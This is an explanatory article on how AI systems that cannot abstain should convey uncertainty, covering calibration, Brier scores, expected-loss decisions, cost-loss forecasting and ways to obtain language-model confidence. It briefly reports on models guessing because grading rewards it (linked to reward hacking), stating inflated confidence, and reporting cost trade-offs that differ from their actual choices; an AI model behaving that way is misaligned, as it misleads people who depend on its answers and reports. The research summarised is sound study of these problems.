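# Communicating uncertainty when an AI system is not allowed to abstain

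## Forced outputs and what confidence means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often have to give an answer, fill in a field or take an action whether or not they have enough information. An output given under this requirement is a *forced output*. The alternative is *abstention*, which means declining to give the requested output, for example by answering "I don't know". To be honest about doubt, a system that cannot abstain must express it alongside the output, for example with a percentage or the word "probably". Research on the problem comes from decision theory, measurements on language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, like those behind ChatGPT), the psychology of probability words, and experiments on people who work with computer advice.

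Forced outputs in hospital triage predate computers. Emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency, and according to the Emergency Nurses Association (ENA), about 94 percent of US hospitals use the five-level Emergency Severity Index (ESI) to do so. ENA's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook 5th Edition* teaches staff to apply the scale to every patient who comes in, so a triage system that follows it must assign one level even when a patient's symptoms fit two. Insurance software must likewise enter a cause of damage when the claim form requires one, even if the photographs show only a wet ceiling. A software agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, must also choose between possible next steps when it can't reach that user.

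*Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 physicians in Belgium, five of them radiologists. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," one radiologist complained. The physicians worried that AI tends to return an answer where a doctor would stay uncertain or keep several possibilities open, and so gives an impression of certainty that the case may not support. They saw the most value for AI in the "gray zones" of diagnosis, where they also trusted its output least. The radiologist's complaint fairly describes how a forced output looks to the person who receives it, but eleven interviews cannot show how often such software overcommits, and four of the eleven physicians had never used AI in their practice.

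### What forces an output

Triage forces a choice because patients have to be seen in some order. A nurse who declines to choose a level has still given the patient a place in the queue. The agent with the absent user is in a similar position, since waiting is also a choice with consequences. Better software would not remove this pressure, because it comes from the task itself.

An output format can force a model to give a definite answer even when the task does not require one. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, ran seven language models on 39,375 past cases from a university hospital in Thessaloniki. One fixed prompt told every model to return an ESI level, a referral clinic from a list of 15, and a 1 or 0 for hospital admission, in that order. It included no code for uncertainty. The researchers excluded replies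 that broke the format, 2.1% of cases for one version of GPT-5 and 9.6% for DeepSeek. They would also have excluded a reply such as "level 2 or 3, blood pressure missing".

In the same study, the hospital's own physicians had to choose among the same five levels, but under the hospital's rules they consulted a senior emergency physician when uncertain. The models had no such step. The best of them, DeepSeek, reached a weighted kappa of 0.467 with the physicians' levels, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It is unclear from these data how much a second opinion would have improved agreement, because the models also worked from written notes alone.

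Training is a less visible source of pressure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces part of it to the way developers grade their models. Most popular tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better however unsure the model is. The paper's example is SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a developer who picks models by accuracy would pick o4-mini.

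It is unclear how much of the guessing comes from this incentive. Kalai and colleagues also attribute errors to a lack of knowledge. They predict that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that their analysis names both causes but does not separate them empirically.

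Current models nearly always commit to a recommendation, at least in medicine. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models' answers to patients' respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 gave no explicit triage recommendation in 1.3% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2.0% and Grok 4.1 in 4.0%. All three more often gave recommendations that were not urgent enough, at 4.7%, 9.3% and 13.3% respectively. Most of the recommendations were acceptable, so rarely holding back is not a fault in itself.

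Measuring the effect of forced answers directly requires asking the same questions with and without an option to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. When forced to choose, it got 63.7% right. With a fifth option for abstaining, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Per 1,000 questions, it gave 229 fewer wrong answers and 337 fewer right ones when it could abstain. The exact split partly reflects the wording of the second prompt, which advised caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all had one. The forced answers clearly reflected a good deal of knowledge, but a reader who saw only "option 2" could not tell which answers to rely on.

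### Which value, and how far to believe it

A forced output does not, on its own, show how strongly the system's information supports it. "Level 3" in a triage record looks the same whether the system gave that level a probability of 95% or 40%. The best available answer can also be more likely wrong than right, as when four options have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

Here, *confidence* means the probability that the system assigns to its output being correct. *Stated confidence* is that probability when a language model writes it out itself, as a number or in words.

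*Calibration* is agreement between a system's confidence and how often it is right. Outputs given 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of outputs, so a single answer cannot confirm or refute it. A common measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of outputs with similar confidence, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin.

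*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence does no better than chance at separating them, and 1 means every correct output has higher confidence than every wrong one.

A system can have either property without the other. The table shows three imaginary systems that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. The Brier score in the last column measures the error in the confidence figures, and lower is better.

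| System | Confidence on its 60 right answers | Confidence on its 40 wrong answers | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes | No (AUROC 0.5) | 0.24 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.90 | No | Perfectly (AUROC 1) | 0.32 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | No | No (AUROC 0.5) | 0.33 |

System A's confidence matches its accuracy on average but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. System B's confidence is far too high, but anyone who has learned to distrust its "0.90" can find every error. System B is also easier to fix, because developers can rescale its confidence, for instance by temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues did this for GPT-4o with a constant of 4.1, a large correction toward less extreme figures, and reached a calibration error of 0.046. The AUROC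 was 0.90, and they note that rescaling doesn't change it because the order of the answers stays the same. For the same reason, rescaling can't make system A's confidence useful for finding errors.

In the abstention experiment, GPT-4o answered 434 of the 1,000 questions when it could abstain, and 134 of those answers were wrong. Suppose the researchers had instead kept only the 434 forced answers with the highest confidence. If the AUROC of 0.90 holds for these questions, at most about 80 of those answers could be wrong. Forced answers with usable confidence figures can therefore serve a reader better than letting the model decide when to abstain.

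### Scoring confidence

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, charges each output the squared difference between confidence and outcome:

(confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Take an answer that is right 60% of the time. A system that states 0.9 pays (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 when it is right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of

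0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

If it states 0.6 instead, it pays 0.16 or 0.36, for an average of

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

Plain accuracy gives both systems the same mark, 60%, because it looks only at the value and ignores the second message altogether.

If the true chance of being right is *p* and the system states *q*, the average penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the penalty for misstating the chance, and it accounts for the difference. It is 0.09 for the system that states 0.9 and zero only when *q* equals *p*, so overstating and understating confidence both increase the penalty. The second term, 0.24 here, remains even when the system states the chance correctly. Only better information can lower it, by separating the 60% cases into some that are almost certainly right and others that are almost certainly wrong.

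### Where the doubt comes from

A single confidence number doesn't show why the system is unsure. Suppose the insurance software enters "burst pipe" as the cause of damage with a confidence of 0.6. The plumber's report may be missing, in which case the software should name the report, since reading it would settle the question. Or the request may be ambiguous, because "cause" could mean the pipe or the frost that split it. If the software has strong evidence for both, 0.6 is misleading, and the reader needs to know which meaning the software chose. A confidence of 0.6 could also appear in a field for whether the damage will recur next winter. That depends partly on the weather and no document will settle it, so the probability is the useful information to report.

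*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. It illustrates the second with a coin that someone flips and covers without looking. Before the flip, a probability of one half describes chance. After the coin lands, the same probability describes only ignorance, which looking at the coin would end. Extra knowledge can change the figure, since a coin that starts heads-up lands heads-up about 51% of the time. Suspecting that the coin came from a trickster is more serious, because it casts doubt on the model that produced the figure. The paper therefore also distinguishes *direct* uncertainty about a fact from *indirect* uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind a claim. A 0.6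 based on a full claims file has less indirect uncertainty than a 0.6 based on one blurred photograph, but the number alone does not show this difference.

Common methods of estimating a language model's confidence do badly when uncertainty comes from something other than missing knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 methods on five models with 539 questions, each in three versions. One version had a single correct answer, another accepted any of several answers, such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and the third was ambiguous because it left out a detail needed to answer it. The paper scored each method by how well it ranked good responses above bad ones, from 0 for random order to 1 for perfect order. Asking the model to state its confidence scored 0.61 on the single-answer questions, 0.26 on those with several valid answers, and 0.42 on a mixture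 of single-answer and ambiguous questions. These scores are averages across models that differed considerably, but all 16 methods had lower average scores in both of the latter settings than on single-answer questions alone.

The errors ran in opposite directions. When *N* answers are equally good, a model may spread its probability over them and give each only 1/*N*, so a correct answer looks like a guess. But confidence here means the probability that an answer is correct, not the probability that the model gives that particular answer. On ambiguous questions, the models nearly always picked one reading and answered it consistently, so the methods measured less uncertainty than they did for ordinary mistakes. A limited check on two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, showed a similar decline.

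Language models seem to detect more uncertainty than their answers show. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that they can recognise ambiguous questions when asked to judge the ambiguity, yet rarely request clarification when they just have to respond. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal activity on pairs of nearly identical prompts. Missing information was associated with words such as "cannot" and "unable", and conflicting evidence with "controversial". This work is preliminary, but it suggests that some trace of the kind of doubt exists inside the model before the output reduces it to a value.

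Sorting doubt by source has limits, though. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates unclear input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in a model's word choice, but notes that the three overlap in practice. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives one reason ambiguity and ignorance are hard to separate. A question about *The Jungle Book* may have a different answer for each of two films. A model that knows both films can ask which one the user means. A model that knows only one has only one answer and no sign that the question is ambiguous, so its high confidence reflects a gap in its knowledge.

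## Choosing which output to give

A system that has a probability for each possible answer still has to pick one. The most probable answer is the right choice when every mistake is equally bad, but mistakes seldom are. Sending home a patient who is having a heart attack is worse than keeping a healthy one overnight. Decision theory handles this with a *loss*, a number for how bad a given output is when a given state of the world is true. The system then chooses the output with the lowest *expected loss*, which is its average loss over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities:

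expected loss of output *a* = sum over all states *s* of P(*s*) × loss(*a*, *s*)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies this rule to programs that assign labels. Elkan points out that the best choice may be to act as if one label were true even when another is more probable. For example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

### The threshold for acting

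Many forced outputs come down to yes or no, such as admitting a patient or blocking a payment. Let *p* be the probability that the action is needed, C1 the cost of acting needlessly and C2 the cost of failing to act when it was needed. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × C1, and not acting has an expected loss of *p* × C2. Acting is better when

(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2,

which rearranges to

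*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If an unnecessary action causes a loss of 100 and a failure to act when needed causes a loss of 900, the threshold for acting is 100/1,000, or 10%. At a probability of 12%, acting has an expected loss of 88 and not acting 108, so the system should act even though the action is 88% likely to be unnecessary. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. When they are equal, it is 50%. Elkan notes that standard learning programs implicitly use this threshold because they are designed to maximize accuracy.

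The threshold can also change from case to case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank 20 dollars in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth 20 dollars, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. The bank should therefore refuse a 1,000-dollar payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, but a 50-dollar payment only above about 23%, so someone who sees only "refused" learns little about how likely fraud was.

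The same goes for medical advice from language models. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gave models emergency cases along with different costs for missed emergencies and unnecessary escalation. Capable models changed their recommendations when the stated costs changed. People often ask for such recommendations without stating any costs, and the answer then reflects a trade-off between the two errors that nobody chose. Asking the model what trade-off it made may not help, because *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that the cost ratios models reported differed from the ratios their choices implied.

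### Best guess or precaution

The insurance form from the previous section has more than two options. Suppose the software assigns a probability of 55% to a burst pipe, 35% to a flood and 10% to a roof leak. Recording another cause when the damage came from a flood costs 2,000, perhaps because nobody then tests the walls for contaminated water. Recording a flood when a pipe burst costs 400, for an unnecessary inspection. Every other error costs 500.

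| Entry | Loss if pipe (55%) | Loss if flood (35%) | Loss if roof (10%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe | 0 | 2,000 | 500 | 750 |
| Flood | 400 | 0 | 500 | 270 |
| Roof leak | 500 | 2,000 | 0 | 975 |

For "burst pipe", the sum is 0.35 × 2,000 + 0.10 × 500 = 750. For "flood", it is 0.55 × 400 + 0.10 × 500 = 270. The best entry is therefore "flood", even though the software gives it a 65% chance of being false. If the roof leak stays at 10%, "flood" remains the best entry until its probability drops from 35% to 15%.

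"Burst pipe" is the *best guess* here, the most probable value, while "flood" is a *precautionary entry*, a value chosen because it does less harm if wrong. Either can be sensible, but readers can't tell which one a field labelled "cause of damage" contains, and most will take the entry for a belief. Over 100 claims like this one, the records would show 100 floods when about 35 happened. An actuary who set flood premiums from those records would overestimate flooding almost threefold.

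*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a forecast's *consistency* with the forecaster's judgment, its *quality*, or how well it matches what happens, and its *value* to the people who use it. "Burst pipe" is more consistent with the software's judgment and is right more often, but "flood" has more value. An insurer who measures the software by accuracy alone will push it toward "burst pipe", even though that entry costs more.

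Doctors make precautionary choices too. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who remotely examines a photo of a patient's skin. Even if psoriasis is more likely than melanoma, the doctor may do better to follow up as if it were melanoma, because missing a melanoma loses valuable time. But the doctor can write "probably psoriasis" in the notes and still refer the patient to a specialist. On a form with a single field, one answer has to convey both the likely diagnosis and the precaution.

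The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who argued that choosing an action is different from accepting a hypothesis, even if we would choose the same action knowing the hypothesis to be true. The cleanest way to keep the two separate is to have one field for the most likely cause and another for how to handle the claim. If there is only one field, a precautionary entry needs a note, where the form has room, such as "flood, entered as a precaution; burst pipe more likely, 55% against 35%". Adding only the confidence could make things worse, since "flood, 35%" looks like a malfunction, or like a sign that every other cause is even less likely.

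These comparisons depend on the probabilities. If the software had wrongly given the pipe 80% and the flood 10%, "burst pipe" would have appeared to have the lower expected loss, at 250 against 370, but its real expected loss would still have been 750. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026) shows that if the probabilities are calibrated, the expected losses computed from them match the user's actual average losses, and no other way of using the same probabilities does better than choosing the output with the lowest expected loss.

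Simeone also shows that the information a reader needs depends on their attitude to risk. A reader who wants the lowest average loss needs all the probabilities, but one who wants protection against bad outcomes can use a *prediction set*, a list of candidate answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Here the set "burst pipe or flood" has a 90% probability of containing the true cause. If the true cause is in that set, entering "burst pipe" could cost 2,000, but entering "flood" can cost at most 400, so a cautious reader picks "flood" without knowing which cause is more likely. The set alone is not enough to calculate the average loss of 270.

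### Which number to enter

Fields for numbers raise the same problem less visibly. Suppose the form also asks for the repair cost, and the software considers five amounts equally likely: 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 6,000 and 13,000. The right entry depends on how the insurer loses from errors:

| What the insurer loses | Right entry | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the error as a percentage of the true cost | A weighted median that favours small amounts | 2,000 |
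| The size of the error | The median | 3,000 |
| The square of the error | The mean | 5,000 |
| The size of the error, three times over if the entry is too low | The 75th percentile | 6,000 |

The last row follows from the same reasoning as the threshold for acting. Raising the entry by one dollar saves three dollars if the true cost is higher and wastes one if it is lower. Raising the entry is therefore worthwhile until the probability that the true cost is lower reaches 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. In general, if each dollar of underestimate costs *u* and each dollar of overestimate costs *o*, the right entry is the *quantile* at *u*/(*u* + *o*), meaning the true cost has that probability of being lower than the entry.

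The mean is also the right entry when someone will add up many fields. Over 1,000 claims like this one, the insurer should expect to pay about 5 million. The median is closer on average to the true cost of a single claim, but adding up the medians would give 3 million and leave the reserve 2 million short.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, used a simulation to show how misleading results can be when the forecast doesn't match the error measure. Three forecasters predicted a volatile asset price 100,000 times. The "statistician" knew how the prices arose and always forecast the true mean, the "optimist" always forecast 5, and the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician won easily on squared error, but the pessimist won narrowly on absolute error, with 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and by a wide margin on percentage error. The mean was the wrong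 summary of the statistician's knowledge for those last two measures. Forecasting the median would have reduced the statistician's absolute error to 0.86.

In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, 44% to 52% of respondents used percentage error to evaluate forecasts, which favours low forecasts. He argues that whoever asks for a number must either disclose in advance how they will score it or name the summary they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile. Someone filling in a form field labelled only "estimated cost" has neither piece of information.

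A system that has to fill such a field should label the number, for example "6,000 (75th percentile; median 3,000)". Otherwise a manager may mistake 6,000 for the typical cost and add a safety margin to a figure that already includes one.

### One forecast, many users

So far we have assumed that the system knows the costs. Weather services usually don't, because thousands of people with different stakes read the same forecast. Meteorologists study this problem with the *cost-loss model*. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to the early twentieth century. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, cites a 1977 article by Murphy among its main sources.

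In this model, a user can pay a cost C to protect against bad weather. A user who doesn't protect loses L if the bad weather comes and nothing otherwise. If the probability of bad weather is *q*, protecting costs C and not protecting costs *q* × L on average, so the user should protect when *q* is greater than C/L.

The threshold C1/(C1 + C2) is equivalent to the earlier threshold, C/L. Needless protection wastes C, so C1 = C. A user who fails to protect loses L but saves the C that protection would have cost, so C2 = L − C, and C1 + C2 = L. An easy mistake is to use all of L for C2, which, with C = 100 and L = 1,000, gives a threshold of 9.1% instead of 10%.

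Suppose the forecast gives a 20% chance of frost tonight. An apple grower can run heaters for $300 and would otherwise lose $10,000 of blossom in a frost, so heating is worthwhile if the chance of frost is above 3%. A builder can postpone pouring concrete for $4,000 and would lose $10,000 if the fresh concrete froze, so postponing is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40%. Given the 20% figure, both can decide correctly: the grower should run the heaters, and the builder should pour the concrete. Without protection, each loses $2,000 on average. Advice alone would therefore serve one of them badly, since "protect" would cost the builder an extra $2,000 on average and "no need to protect" would cost the grower an extra $1,700.

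A yes/no forecast has a similar problem. Suppose frost comes on 20 nights out of 100, and the forecaster predicts it on 25 nights, correctly on 15 of them. A builder who follows the forecast pays 25 × 4,000 for postponements and 5 × 10,000 for missed frosts, a total of 150,000, compared with 200,000 for never postponing. A grower who follows it pays 57,500, and would do better to ignore it and run the heaters every night for 30,000.

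Frost occurred on 15 of the 25 nights when this forecaster predicted frost (60%) and on 5 of the 75 nights when the forecast was "no frost" (about 7%). The grower should heat in both cases. A yes/no forecast can help only users whose thresholds lie between those two probabilities.

Richardson measured how much real forecasts help different users. His scale runs from 0, for a forecast no better than always or never protecting, to 1, for a perfect forecast. The forecast in the builder example above would score 0.42. He applied the scale to five-day-ahead rain forecasts by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in the winter of 2001–02. The yes/no forecast reached about 0.4 for users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 and had no value for ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities from the Centre's ensemble, a set of forecasts run under slightly different conditions, helped a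 much wider range of users.

Yes/no forecasts are often least useful to the people with the most to lose from a missed warning. The cost-loss ratios Richardson collected from studies of actual decisions include 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. They concern different kinds of weather, so they don't map directly onto his rain forecasts, but they are all low. A forecaster can't fix this by changing the probability at which the forecast becomes a yes, because a threshold that suits a grower would make a builder stop work far too often.

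AI weather models show the same pattern. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) modified Aardvark Weather, a model that gives a single forecast, to produce an ensemble. For unusually high or low values of variables such as temperature and wind, the original one-day forecast had value for cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. Some of that gain may come from better forecasting, because the ensemble's average was also more accurate than the original forecast. These calculations assume that users know their costs and follow their thresholds exactly, which people in experiments may not do.

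Jeffrey argued more generally that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, only assign probabilities to them. He was replying to philosophers who held that scientists must make value judgements, because accepting a hypothesis requires deciding how much evidence is enough. The hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus may be probable enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine, so the scientist can't know how much harm a mistake would do. Software that fills in a database for unknown future users is in much the same position.

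Probabilities also let readers add their own knowledge. Suppose a claims handler learns that the river near the damaged house stayed low and that the software had no river data. A low river is ten times as likely without a flood as with one, so the probability of a flood falls from 35% to about 5%, and that of a burst pipe rises to 80%. The expected loss of entering "burst pipe" is now about 175, against 394 for "flood", so the best entry changes. A handler who had received only the word "flood" could not have worked this out. Hullman and colleagues point out that a calibrated probability is enough for a rational reader only if that reader has no other relevant information. A reader who does have some can lose by treating the system's figure as final.

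*Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) examines whether one published series of probabilities can serve every user. Existing methods can ensure that, in the long run, no user does much worse than they would by relying on any fixed probability, such as the base rate. Some users could still do better with a forecasting method designed for their own decision.

A probability meant for many users needs to refer to a precise event, such as "frost at ground level before 6 a.m.". A grower and a builder can't both use the same 20% forecast if one of them thinks it refers to air temperature.

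### When a recommendation serves better

The case for sending probabilities depends on readers knowing how bad each kind of error would be for them and having time to think. A smoke alarm that announced a 15% chance of fire would not help people it had just woken. Its designers know a missed fire is far worse than a false alarm, so it makes sense for them to set the threshold in advance.

In the insurance example, a new clerk who doesn't know that missed floods are expensive will see 55%, 35% and 10% and choose "burst pipe", with an expected loss of 750. Following the recommendation to enter "flood" reduces the expected loss to 270, saving an average of 480 per claim. The recommendation doesn't require exact costs. With the other figures unchanged, "flood" remains the best entry as long as missing a flood costs more than about 630. If missing a flood costs only 300 under a particular policy,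 "burst pipe" is the best entry and following the recommendation increases the expected loss.

The system should give the costs its recommendation assumes and the point at which the recommendation would change, for example "Record as flood. This assumes that missing a flood costs 2,000; if it costs less than about 630, record burst pipe." A clerk in a hurry can stop after the first sentence. The system should also keep the probabilities available for anyone who has different costs or learns something new.

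It is less clear whether a language model can turn stated penalties into a recommendation by itself. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could answer questions or abstain. A correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 91%. The models barely changed their behaviour as the penalty rose and almost never abstained. When the researchers applied the threshold themselves to the models' stated confidence, all ten models scored better on a set of very hard questions. GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Even with the threshold applied, every model would have done better by always abstaining, which scores zero, because the models' stated confidence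 was much too high.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on forced choices between acting and holding back. One case described a student who had failed every course so far. The penalty was 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then dropped out, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is above 9.1%. When asked for just a probability and a decision, the models made decisions that contradicted their own probabilities in a quarter to a half of cases.

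The probabilities also changed when the prompt included costs, typically by around 0.2 beyond random variation, although the evidence about the student was the same. This is a serious problem for any output that several people will use. A probability that already includes some caution is no longer a belief, and a reader who applies a low threshold to it adds caution a second time.

Reasoning step by step helped the larger of these models considerably. Three of the six then contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of cases. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found better results when it let models accept or decline contracts. Their choices were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. The findings may differ because of the tasks or the models, but a developer doesn't have to determine which. It is safer to ask the model for probabilities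 before it sees any losses, and then compute the expected losses in ordinary software.

That calculation is impossible if a cost is missing. Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text in half of their cases. When asked directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. The trained models reported the probability, named the missing cost and made no decision. A system that has to enter a decision anyway can enter its best guess, label it as a guess, and name the missing cost that could change it.

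## Where a language model's confidence comes from

The expected-loss calculation needs a probability for each possible output, which a language model doesn't directly provide. Developers commonly estimate it by reading the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, asking it to state its confidence as a number, asking it in a second pass whether its answer is correct, or repeating the question and counting how often the same answer comes back. These methods can give quite different figures for the same answer.

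### Four ways to get a number

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the insurance software has to enter cause 1, 2 or 3, the developer can read the probability of each digit when the model writes its answer, for example 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra computation, but some providers don't release them. They are also harder to use for free text, where a model may split its probability between wordings such as "burst pipe" and "broken pipe".

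Token probabilities become less informative when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The reasoning has usually settled on an answer by the end, so the answer gets a probability close to 1 even if the reasoning was shaky. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested answer probabilities as a measure of confidence in a reasoning model that got 63% of its answers right. The calibration error was 0.36, and it would have been 0.37 if the model had been completely certain of every answer.

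Stated confidence is a number from 0 to 100, or a phrase from a list, that the prompt asks the model to give with its answer. This needs only a few extra tokens and works with any model that returns text. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of the answer, and the number is often at the top of the scale. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 stated 100 for more than 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. None of the four models in that experiment got more than half of the questions right.

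In a second call, the model receives the question and its own answer and judges whether the answer is correct. Researchers call the result *P(True)*. The developer can ask for a number or compare the scores of the tokens "True" and "False". If the score for "True" is higher by *z*, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), so a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The main weakness of this method is that the same model does the checking, so the error that produced a wrong answer can also lead it to mark that answer correct.

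The developer measures agreement by having the model answer the same question several more times, with some randomness, and taking the share of answers that match the original. Three extra samples require three extra calls and allow only four values: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The developer also has to decide what counts as a match. A refinement called *semantic entropy* groups answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Neither method detects a false answer that the model gives every time.

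### Comparing the methods

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these methods on the same 99 trivia questions, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. It does not test token probabilities.

| Method | DeepSeek: AUROC | DeepSeek: calibration error | Sonnet: AUROC | Sonnet: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
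| Number stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| Second pass | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |

The method that used the least computation did best or nearly best. The second pass made DeepSeek too cautious. Its confidence averaged 78%, though 91% of its answers were right. Agreement between samples was the worst method for separating right answers from wrong ones. All three extra samples repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Averaging agreement with stated confidence did not reliably help.

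Each model made only eight or nine errors, so a single confident mistake can change its AUROC by up to about 0.1, and we can't tell from the table whether a stated number or a second pass is better. The questions were also easy for these models, and stated confidence does much worse on harder tests, as Kumaran's results below show.

Small changes in how a model is asked for its confidence also change the score. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the second-pass confidence again, once with a paraphrased prompt and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The scores changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. If a company sends every answer below 0.8 to a human, rewording the prompt would change whether four to nine answers in this set are sent, roughly as many as the model got wrong. A threshold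 is therefore only meaningful for the exact prompt that produced the scores.

Errors in the answer key can make a model look overconfident. One reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model's answer of eight was correct. Checking all apparent errors by hand raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 91% and Sonnet's from 88% to 92%.

A model can give a confidence figure for each claim in a longer answer. In a small trial with 20 short biographies, DeepSeek gave an average confidence of 92% to claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% to claims that it contradicted. Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, and DeepSeek gave one of them at least 90%. The figures ranked the claims fairly well, but a reader who took 83% literally would have trusted the false claims too much.

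A system that must answer sometimes also has to choose between several candidate answers to the same question. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, reports that well-calibrated scores are often a poor guide to this choice. A system could give every candidate 90% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones and be calibrated overall, but its scores would not help it choose between two candidates for a hard question.

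### What the model does with its confidence

Confidence figures are more useful if they reflect something that guides the model's behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues, whose abstention experiment appeared earlier, tested whether they do. They used GPT-4o's token probabilities from the version of the questions where it had to answer to predict which questions it would skip once it could abstain. These probabilities predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

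To show that confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They found the pattern of activity that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence answers and added or subtracted it while the model ran. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% over the same range. Most of the effect came from a shift in confidence between the real options and the option to abstain.

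The signal that would have led GPT-4o to abstain was measurable even when it could not abstain, so a developer with access to the token probabilities can still report it when the model is forced to answer.

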